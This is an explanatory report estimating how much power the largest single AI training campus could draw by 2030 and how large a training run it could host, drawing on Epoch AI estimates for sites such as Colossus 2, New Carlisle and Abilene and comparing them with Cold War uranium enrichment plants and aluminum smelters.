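# How much power one AI training site could draw by 2030, and how much training it would allow

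## What a site's power rating means and why it limits training

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The industry measures its size by electrical power, in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), because power largely determines how many chips a site can run. At the end of November 2026, the largest known site had about 1.2 GW for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Developers have proposed much larger sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites a claim by the developer Crusoe that its Wyoming campus can grow to 10 GW.

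### What happens in a training run

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running text through the model and adjusting the parameters until its predictions improve. A frontier training run produces a model that is among the most capable of its time, or close to it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent run at around 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, shared among hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also use their own designs. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure covers only the final run. Companies use many times as much computation on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release.

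The chips have to work together. In the simplest arrangement, the developer puts a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and gives each group a different share of a batch of text. Each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to adjust each parameter. The groups then exchange and combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. The next batch begins only after this update. Chips within each group also exchange data, because engineers split the model's layers, and even single matrix multiplications, between them.

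This cycle is short. Epoch AI calculated that a hypothetical 100-day run at 10 GW would make about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. The site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while the chips compute and perhaps 7 MW while they communicate. Because the chips work in lockstep, one slow chip also holds up all the others. This caused problems for engineers at Meta when they had to limit power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that throttling even a single GPU can slow an entire job, and recommends spreading any power cut evenly over all the job's chips.

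### Why developers want one site

Chips that exchange data this often work better when they are close together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) names the speed of light as a key bottleneck. The company chose two-story buildings for its Fairwater data centers so it could stack racks in three dimensions and shorten the cables between them. Shorter cables reduce delay and cost and improve bandwidth and reliability.

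Delay is probably not the decisive reason for keeping a whole run on one campus, however. Light in fiber covers a kilometer in about five microseconds, which is short compared with the few seconds between updates. Epoch AI considers training across several distant campuses technically feasible, but still expects developers to prefer a single large campus where they can get one. Long links add points of failure and complicate scheduling and the regular saving of a run's progress. Using several sites also means getting several sets of permits and dealing with several local markets for labor and materials. A single cluster is also more flexible if training methods change, because it can run any scheme designed for scattered sites, while a scheme that needs heavy communication may work only on a single cluster.

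It is less certain how long the preference for single-site training will last. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gave a best guess that it would remain the norm for two more years, but called this "far from clear". Microsoft was already saying that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of one facility.

### Power as a budget for chips

Ardestani and colleagues describe how a power limit turns into a limit on computing. Their data center had a fixed budget of 150 MW. The number of chips that fit is, in simplified form,

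N = P / g

where P is the power budget and g is the power that each chip takes up, including its share of the server, the network and supporting equipment. Total output is then N times the performance of one chip.

Planners have some choice over g. Nvidia's GB200 chips can run at up to 1,200 watts each, and at that setting about 74,000 of them would have fit within the 150 MW. At 960 watts each chip is slightly slower, but about 86,000 fit, and Ardestani and colleagues project that the cluster as a whole does around 11% more work. Meta installed about 83,000, partly because of limits in the network switches. The choice of chip matters more than the setting. With the older Nvidia H100, the same 150 MW would have held 108,000 chips and delivered roughly half the output. A power rating therefore limits a site's computing only for a given generation of hardware.

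The same engineers call electricity the most significant bottleneck in AI development, ahead of the supply of chips. This is the view of one company, which has a large number of chips. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by power engineers at Aalborg University, also concludes that energy availability and grid-connection capacity are the main constraints on building AI data centers.

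### Power and energy

Power is the amount of energy produced or used per unit of time. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, gives the example of a generator that produces 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) when it runs at 1 MW for one hour, and 0.5 MWh when it runs at half that output for the same time. A campus that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a day and 2,400 GWh in 100 days.

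Annual energy use can also be converted to average power. Seattle uses around 9 million MWh of electricity a year, according to Epoch AI. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of about 1 GW. But a grid connection has to carry peak power, which can be much higher than the average, so annual energy use is a poor guide to how large a campus can become.

### One campus, several true figures

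*IT power* is the electrical capacity available to a site's servers, network equipment and storage. *Facility power* is the capacity the whole site needs, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. *Power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A site with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 1.2 GW of facility power.

The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), defines PUE as a ratio of energies, which operators measure over a period of time. The ratio of capacities at full load, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls "peak PUE", is more useful for sizing a connection. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the ordinary average because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. Where it lacks evidence about a specific site, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies,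 such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Those values look reasonable for new sites. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52, but many old buildings raise that average, and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. A 1 GW supply supports about 830 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, but only about 710 MW at 1.4.

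Even IT power exceeds the power of the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that all IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. With a PUE of 1.4, the site needs 2.44 watts for each watt that reaches a GPU.

*Energized capacity* is the power a site can draw now, as opposed to power its owner has requested, contracted or announced. *Actual draw* is the power the site takes from its supply at a given moment, which is usually lower than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance reduce average consumption to 60–80% of capacity.

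OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how much the power figures for one site can differ. Its developer planned a 1.2 GW site. Epoch AI estimates that in March 2026, with two buildings in operation, it had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. By late November its IT power had reached 824 MW. The other current figures in the table follow from that number and the ratios above.

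| Figure for the Abilene campus | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Planned size | 1.2 GW |
| Energized facility power, November 2026 | 1.15 GW |
| Energized IT power, November 2026 | 0.82 GW |
| Average draw, at 60–80% of facility power | 0.7–0.9 GW |
| Power of the GPUs alone, at full load | 0.47 GW |
| Energized IT power, March 2026 | 0.21 GW |

A news report could correctly use any of these figures, so it is easy to mistakenly compare one site's planned facility power with another's energized IT power. At Abilene in March, those two measures differed by almost a factor of six.

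### Units of computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs these operations, just as power is the rate at which energy is used.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate of a single Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI takes as 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for numbers stored in 8 bits. The rate is lower for longer numbers, which the chip processes more slowly.

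No run reaches the peak rate. *Utilization* is the share of peak FLOP/s that a run turns into useful work. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites 40% to 70% for frontier models, while Epoch AI assumed 30% for its hypothetical 10 GW run.

Abilene's hardware, for example, amounts to about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at peak. At 40% utilization, the entire campus could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a day and a half. Frontier runs typically last several months, so the largest run a campus could host may be far bigger than any its users choose to make there.

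### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of AI capability depend partly on how much computation developers can put into one model. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year. If that continues, a frontier run could require 10 GW by the end of the decade. Ostrovsky points out that the largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW. Extending the trend in training computation to 2030 therefore assumes either a campus of unprecedented size or a run that spans several campuses. Epoch AI thinks developers would spread runs across campuses before they slowed down. If so, a low ceiling for one site is weak evidence for slower progress overall.

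The answer also matters for oversight. Gigawatt campuses are hard to hide because thousands of people build them and their cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, as Epoch AI has shown at Abilene. But finding a site does not reveal who is training what there, since the contracts that assign its chips to AI companies are often secret. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued in March 2025 that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models, but that a shift toward reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, could make this harder. A frontier training run on machines scattered across the ordinary internet seems unlikely for now. Epoch AI considers it technically feasible but doubts it could gather enough computation this decade.

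### The question and the steps toward an answer

The question is how much IT power the largest single AI campus will have energized by 31 December 2030, and how large a training run, in FLOP, that campus could host.

Epoch AI defines a *campus*, or site, as one or more AI data-center buildings that are close together and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It sets no hard limit on distance but uses less than 10 km as a rule of thumb. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all have data centers in New Albany, Ohio, but under this definition, separately owned and operated sites do not form one campus, however close they are. The definition does not require a network between the buildings, but estimating how much training a site would allow requires assuming one.

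The training run a site "could host" is a maximum, which assumes that the operator uses the entire campus for one job. Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that real sites often run many jobs in parallel or divide their capacity among several users. The run would also take months, so a campus that reached full power on the last day of 2030 would finish its largest run in 2031.

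The estimate proceeds in this order:

1. Measure the IT power that the largest campuses can draw today, and compare it with the load of earlier industrial sites.
2. Project the growth of the record to the end of 2030.
3. Test the projection against the grid: how long a connection takes, how many gigawatts transmission lines can bring to one point, and how much time a site can save by agreeing to cut its draw when the grid is short of power.
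4. Discount requests and announcements that are unlikely to become energized capacity by the deadline.
5. Consider sites outside the United States, especially where power is plentiful.
6. Convert the resulting gigawatts into FLOP, using assumptions about chips, utilization and the length of the run.

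## Measuring what the largest campuses can draw today

Few owners publish how much power their campuses can draw, so most public figures come from outsiders, mainly Epoch AI. By early December 2026, Epoch AI had estimated the capacity of 99 sites at a total of 15.7 GW of IT power.

### From satellite image to megawatts

Epoch AI usually begins its search for a site with a company announcement, a news story or a third-party database. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they already knew a similar Amazon site in Indiana. They find other sites by accident. While looking for Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

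From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse surrounded by cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Identifying these features requires satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires a resolution finer than 30 centimeters per pixel.

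The cooling units are the most useful for estimating power, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat that they have to remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The estimate is then

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

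The overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the units also remove.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the usual industry conversion of 3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW.

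The model is usually less exact. Where the researchers had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it. The model may be less accurate than this range suggests, since they had adjusted it using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be twice or half the prediction, depending on how hard the operator runs it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which they knew was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI now puts the site's first phase at 369 MW.

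Permits are more useful for finding out what a developer plans to build. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air permit for them, and the application lists their number and size. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, although the largest AI campuses increasingly install less backup capacity than that. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. But plans change, and a permit does not show how much of the equipment is running.

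Where researchers know how many chips a site has, and of what type, they can leave the cooling aside:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor accounts for IT equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than the one based on cooling, but owners rarely disclose the information it requires.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI. A filing for the sale of SpaceX shares described a first cluster with about 210 MW of "compute power", a second with 220 MW and a further expansion of over 400 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone. Multiplying the running totals of 210, 430 and 830 MW by 1.14 to include other IT equipment gives IT power of 239, 490 and 946 MW. Estimates of the last figure were about 850 MW based on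 the visible cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the generating equipment. If the company meant all IT equipment, the correct figure would be 830 MW, so the interpretation of "compute power" changes the estimate about as much as the choice of method does.

At Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Oracle, which owns the chips, has since given a figure that works out to 103 MW of IT power per building. With a PUE of 1.4, that is 144 MW of facility power.

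Taking all its methods together, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that range is roughly 710 to 1,400 MW.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists report, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's project, acknowledges that the images don't show what is indoors but says they are useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz are largely right about images on their own, since the best estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene depended on company disclosures.

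### The ranking in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle, and Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. The figures for New Carlisle and Abilene are unchanged, Prometheus is fourth at 676 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta is fifth at 636 MW. The extra 300 MW at Colossus 2 came earlier than in Epoch AI's August timeline, which showed no further addition before February 2027.

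The order of the top two is uncertain. If the errors are independent and log-normally distributed, with 80% of them within a factor of 1.4, there is about a 30% chance that New Carlisle is still larger. The highest of many noisy estimates is also more likely to be too high than too low.

Epoch AI may have missed a site larger than any in its data. It estimates that the data cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centers, because Epoch AI looks for the largest ones first. Its coverage is thinner outside the United States, so a larger site that it missed is more likely to be there.

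Ranking the sites by computing capacity gives a different order. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and New Carlisle 0.82 million, because the Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle deliver less computation per watt than the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

### How six campuses grew

The table gives the IT power of six campuses at each step. The dates and capacities come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Meta Prometheus* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (all 2026), and from the sources for Colossus 2 above. Two monthly averages are calculated from these figures. One divides the latest capacity by the number of months since construction began, and the other divides the capacity added after first power by the number of months since first power.

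| Campus | Construction began | First power | Later steps, total MW | First supply | MW per month since construction began | MW per month since first power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr 2024 | 35 MW, Aug 2024 | 139 (Sep 2024), 278 (Feb 2025), 340 (Jul 2025) | Gas turbines | 23 | 27 |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | 239 MW, Oct 2025 | 490 (Apr 2026), 946 (Jun 2026), 1,246 (Nov 2026) | Gas turbines and batteries | 59 | 75 |
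| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | 398 MW, Jun 2025 | 626 (Dec 2025), 910 (Mar 2026), 1,037 (Oct 2026) | Presumably the grid | 32 | 40 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW, Sep 2025 | 206 (Dec 2025), 412 (May 2026), 618 (Sep 2026), 824 (Nov 2026) | Existing substation | 28 | 55 |
| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | 76 MW, Oct 2025 | 368 (Jan 2026), 471 (Aug 2026), 676 (Nov 2026) | Presumably the grid, then gas plants | 12 | 44 |
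| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | 321 MW, Oct 2025 | 636 (Jun 2026) | Presumably the grid | 17 | 39 |

The fastest starts used existing infrastructure. For Colossus 1, xAI converted an old Electrolux appliance factory and had the first 35 MW running in 109 days. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) give 122 days for the whole original cluster, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 139 MW in early September 2024. According to gentic.news, the company used 35 gas turbines that could generate 420 MW while it waited for grid power. It first ran them as portable units without air permits, since the county required permits only for generators that stayed more than 364 days. Satellite images from March 2025 show a second substation almost connected, and a third followed later that year.

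Colossus 2 took just under eight months to go from land clearing to its first 239 MW. xAI put the site's turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, Epoch AI suggests. gentic.news counts 27 turbines there, with a capacity of up to 495 MW. Colossus 2 also had the fastest growth of any of the six sites, adding 456 MW in ten weeks between April and June 2026. Growth rates over such short intervals are not very reliable, because each increase is dated by an image, a filing or a statement, and the chips may have come online more gradually.

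Abilene had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which its owner expanded in 2024. The expanded substation could supply the first two buildings while workers finished a 1 GW substation and ten gas turbines. The first building still took 16 months, about as long as New Carlisle's first seven. Amazon brought those seven online with about 57 MW each, then added the rest in batches of four, five and two. Epoch AI records backup generators at New Carlisle but no power plant, so the table gives its power source as "presumably the grid". The same reasoning applies to Fairwater Atlanta.

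Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta look slow partly because their timelines are measured from the start of construction. Contractors began clearing land for Prometheus in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, probably for a more ordinary data center. Meta later added rows of tents, which Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes as aluminum frames under weatherproof fabric. City permits in Baxtel's *Meta* show that work on the southern row began between April and August 2025. Four of its six tents were running by the end of August 2026, 12 to 17 months later.

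Faster building methods helped Meta less than they might have because a lack of power delayed those tents. The tents looked structurally complete in May 2026, but builders were still working on them and on the adjacent gas plant, Socrates South. Ohio's regulator had approved the plant in June 2025, according to Cleanview. The plant took about 14 months to go from approval to operation.

After first power, four of the six campuses have added an average of 39 to 55 MW a month. Colossus 2 has added well above that range, at 75 MW, and Colossus 1 has added less. These averages are a better guide to how fast a developer can extend a working campus than averages from the start of construction, which also include the time spent on permits, earthworks and waiting for a first power supply.

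### Promised and observed dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five of these campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. The approximate dates when Amazon, Colossus 2 and Abilene reached that level come from multiplying later estimates of their IT power by a PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the other two. For Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, the table allows for either PUE.

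| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Date reached | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached (0.76–0.89 GW) | Mainly a correction of size |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached (0.81–0.95 GW) | More than 6 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 3½ months |

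The three sites that reached their forecast milestones did so a little over three months late on average, counting from the middle of the forecast month. No single delay means much, because Epoch AI expects its operational dates to be accurate only to within six months 80% of the time, but none of the five sites was early. The forecasts were also made only two to eight months ahead, when construction was far along. From the day of the forecast, the remaining work at the three sites took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as expected.

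The other two sites missed their forecasts for different reasons. The original forecast for Fairwater Atlanta probably overstated its size, since all four buildings were running by June 2026 and the site would still need a PUE of almost 1.6 to reach 1 GW. Prometheus is late. On Epoch AI's current schedule, it will pass 1 GW of facility power 8 to 14 months later than forecast, between January and July 2027, depending on its PUE.

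A few other forecasts can be checked in the same way. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the latest two buildings at New Carlisle that month, but it now puts them in October. The first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin was forecast for March 2026 and came in mid-April. Colossus 2's June expansion came earlier than forecast. Epoch AI had expected it on 1 July and later dated it to 15 June. The November 2025 forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 was also met, as the campus had 1.475 million by the end of November.

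Company statements are harder to assess. xAI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of facility power 12 months after construction began, but it took about 15½ months. In January 2026, Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI could find only about 350 MW of cooling on a satellite image, and by Epoch AI's timeline, 239 MW of IT power was in operation. Facility power passed 1 GW about five months after the announcement, and IT power about ten months after.

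Mark Zuckerberg's promise that Prometheus would come online in 2026 is too vague to be proved wrong. Meta had the first buildings running in October 2025, but on the current schedule the site will not have 1 GW of IT power until 2028. Epoch AI also notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when a cluster of chips comes online.

Regulatory filings for Abilene are more specific, and their accuracy has been mixed. They put the interior work on Building 1 in September 2025, and the building did start running that month. Building 4 was due by late March 2026 but probably started running in late May. Epoch AI took its date for Building 2 from the filing, so the match between the two doesn't show whether the schedule was accurate.

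### Where the estimates go wrong

A finished building may have no working chips in it. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete from above, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. On 22 April, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which meant that only Buildings 1 and 2 were running. To account for this delay, Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and allows longer if it sees no cooling or power equipment.

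Meta's Prometheus campus shows how far off these estimates can be. Infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 showed heat from the roof vents of only four of the six southern tents. About 69% of the neighboring power plant's capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but had no power plant yet. Earlier estimates did not account for this. In its June ranking, Epoch AI credited Prometheus with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, enough for the world record. It now gives 419,000 for the same date, so Meta probably never held that record.

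Some of the November figures carry the same risk. The last 127 MW at New Carlisle and the last 206 MW at Abilene are estimated from how long earlier buildings took, and the last 205 MW at Prometheus is estimated largely from construction schedules for the gas plants. Without these additions, the three sites would be at 910, 618 and 471 MW respectively. The New Carlisle figure is especially hard to check because the cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible external cooling.

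Capacity is also easy to confuse with actual draw. Epoch AI describes Colossus 2 as "drawing 1,246 MW", but that figure is the site's IT capacity. With a PUE of 1.4, the campus would need up to 1.74 GW, and at the usual 60–80% of capacity it would draw 1.0 to 1.4 GW on average. The tracker Cleanview lists the site as operating with 1,563 MW, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the finished campus and so probably includes parts that are not running yet. Colossus 1's capacity fell from 340 to 268 MW in autumn 2025 while workers replaced chillers with cooling towers.

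Rankings also depend on where one site ends and the next begins. Meta's Prometheus stretches the length of a business park and includes buildings that belong to the data-center companies QTS and Vantage. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* also counts rented capacity elsewhere in the region and credits Meta with reaching 1 GW. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* treats three buildings on both sides of the Tennessee–Mississippi line as one cluster. Adding Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 and 2 would give almost 1.6 GW.

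Google would gain most from a looser definition of a site. In Epoch AI's September data, its Ohio sites at Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster had 303, 453 and 137 MW. None is near the top of the ranking, but their combined 893 MW is more than Abilene's capacity. Different definitions may partly explain why two rankings compared in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* disagree about New Carlisle. Epoch AI had it reaching 1 GW first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis placed it fourth. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects its Fairwater campuses across several states, but they still count as separate sites under the 10 km rule.

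Companies share some of these campuses, so a higher-ranked campus may not give any one company more power. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and OpenAI and Microsoft probably share Fairwater Atlanta. New Carlisle ranks below Colossus 2, but its only known user is Anthropic. It offers a single company more IT power than Colossus 2 does if the largest user of Colossus 2 has less than about 83% of that site. How the users divide Colossus 2 is not public.

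## Earlier industrial sites that drew a gigawatt or more

Colossus 2, the largest known AI campus, needs up to 1.74 GW. Two plants that the US government built in the 1950s to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons had larger power supplies, and the biggest aluminum smelters use more than 2 GW. Epoch AI therefore overstated the case in 2024 when it called facilities that consume multiple gigawatts "unprecedentedly massive" and put the demand of smelters at around a gigawatt, "but not much more". Still, nothing on record comes close to the 8 or 10 GW that some developers now propose.

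### Why enrichment needed so much electricity

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that weapons and most reactors rely on. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio raised that share by gaseous diffusion. Compressors forced a uranium gas through barriers with extremely fine pores. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster than the others, so a slightly larger share of them passed through. One pass could raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 0.43% at most. Jordan's *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1967) puts the number of stages needed to reach 90% uranium-235 at about 3,000. Each stage had a compressor with an electric motor, and electricity made up 85–90% of operating costs, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987).

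The wartime plants at Oak Ridge did not yet draw a gigawatt. The site could receive up to 310 MW, and in August 1945, its peak month, it averaged 269 MW, about 0.9% of national generation. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the district, later wrote that the plants had used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this claim against wartime records and found it far too high.

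### Three gigawatt loads in six years

Much larger loads came with the Korean War, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which produced nuclear material for weapons, expanded Oak Ridge and built the other two plants.

The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) built the Kingston coal plant to supply Oak Ridge. Its nine units started between February 1954 and December 1955 and could together generate 1.6 GW. TVA's *The Kingston Steam Plant* (1965) reports that the plant's entire net output went to Oak Ridge. This suggests, indirectly, that the site drew at least 1.6 GW when Kingston ran at full output.

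Two new power plants supplied Paducah. TVA's Shawnee plant had ten units of 150 MW each. Across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois, a group of private utilities built six more units, which Industrial Info Resources' *Electric Energy Invests Millions to Upgrade Illinois Power Plant* (2008) lists at 184 MW each. Together the plants could supply 2.6 GW, and anything above that had to come from the wider grid. The Department of Energy's *Paducah Background* gives 3,000 MW for the period of peak enrichment but gives no year. Another department account gives the same number as the most that Paducah's four switchyards could support, so it may be a capacity and not a measured draw.

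The records for the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant are better. Fifteen private utilities founded the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) solely to supply the plant. In October 1952, OVEC signed a 25-year contract to deliver 1,800 MW continuously, and the parties raised the amount to 1,950 MW in 1956. The Department of Energy's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017) describes this as the largest block of power any single customer in the country had bought. OVEC built two coal plants, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, and 776 circuit miles of high-voltage line. The PORTS Virtual Museum's *X-533 Electrical Switchyard* puts the combined capacity of the site's two switchyards at 2,200 MW.

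The table gives months from the president's approval of each expansion, except for Oak Ridge, where the starting point is the first funding for Kingston. The last column gives the months to the final generating unit at Kingston and Shawnee, and to full production at Portsmouth.

| Enrichment plant | Supply | Power plants built for it | Start of count | Months to first new generating unit | Months to completion |
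|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge expansion | At least 1.6 GW | Kingston, 1,600 MW | January 1951 | 37 | 59 |
| Paducah | Up to 3.0 GW | Shawnee, 1,500 MW; Joppa, 1,104 MW | October 1950 | 30 | 72 |
| Portsmouth | 1.95 GW under contract | Kyger Creek, 1,070 MW; Clifty Creek, 1,284 MW | January 1952 | 37 | 50 |

The enrichment plants began operating before their own power stations did. Portsmouth's first production unit started in September 1954, five months before the first OVEC generators. The AEC had looked for places with enough spare power to cover the gap, and History Associates found that only the Ohio River region had enough among the areas on the AEC's list for the third plant. OVEC delivered power for construction less than two months after signing the contract, over hastily built lines to a neighboring utility. AI developers relied on similar stopgaps at Abilene and the two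 Colossus sites.

Expanding a power plant was faster than building a new one. Kingston's ninth unit was running 28 months after Congress funded it in July 1953, compared with 37 months for the first unit.

Time magazine reported that TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, blamed delays at both Shawnee and Joppa on late equipment and labor problems, which would be familiar to developers today. Joppa was due to start three months before Shawnee but fell behind it, and its estimated cost rose from $126 to $184 per kilowatt. Clapp was comparing his own agency with a private rival, but he admitted that both had missed their original dates.

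Kingston added an average of 29 MW a month from the start of construction, and 66 MW a month after its first unit. The six AI campuses measured earlier have added 12 to 59 MW of IT power a month since construction began, and 27 to 75 MW a month since first power. Their facility power grew 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as their IT power. Colossus 2 is well ahead of Kingston on both measures, but most of the others are not.

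Portsmouth took 50 months to complete, about the time left before the end of 2030. A project approved in December 2026 and built on the same schedule would be finished in early 2031. A 2 GW campus that depends on new power plants must therefore already be under way to meet the deadline, unless its developers can build faster than the AEC and its utilities did.

### Aluminum smelters

A smelter passes a strong electric current through alumina dissolved in molten salt, which separates the aluminum from the oxygen. Modern smelters use roughly 14 MWh of electricity per tonne of metal. Smelters run day and night, so annual output gives a good estimate of average load:

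average load = annual output × energy per tonne / 8,760 hours

Aluminium Bahrain, or Alba, operates one of the largest smelters in the world. It produced about 1.62 million tonnes in 2024, so its average load was approximately

1,620,000 t × 14 MWh/t / 8,760 h ≈ 2,590 MW

The result would be 2.4 GW at 13 MWh per tonne and 2.8 GW at 15 MWh per tonne. Most of this power comes from Alba's own gas-fired plants. Emirates Global Aluminium's smelter at Al Taweelah in Abu Dhabi also has its own gas-fired plant. The smelter produces around 1.5 million tonnes a year, which by the same calculation takes about 2.4 GW.

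A smelter with an average load of 1 GW would produce about 630,000 tonnes a year. Epoch AI's figure therefore fits many large smelters but is too low for the biggest.

### How the loads differ

| | AI campus | Enrichment plant | Aluminum smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest load at one site | About 1.7 GW at full load | About 3 GW | About 2.6 GW |
| How the load grows | Building by building, 27–75 MW of IT power a month after first power | With each new group of stages and generating unit, about 66 MW a month at Kingston | In large steps, as each new row of cells starts |
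| Steadiness | Can swing widely within seconds | Steady, but adjustable over longer periods | Almost constant |
| Effect of an interruption | Work since the last save is lost and chips stand idle | Production stops, though operators can take out small sections | Metal begins to freeze in the cells after a few hours |
| Who paid for the supply | Mostly developers and their customers | The federal government, directly or through long contracts | The owner, often a state-controlled company |

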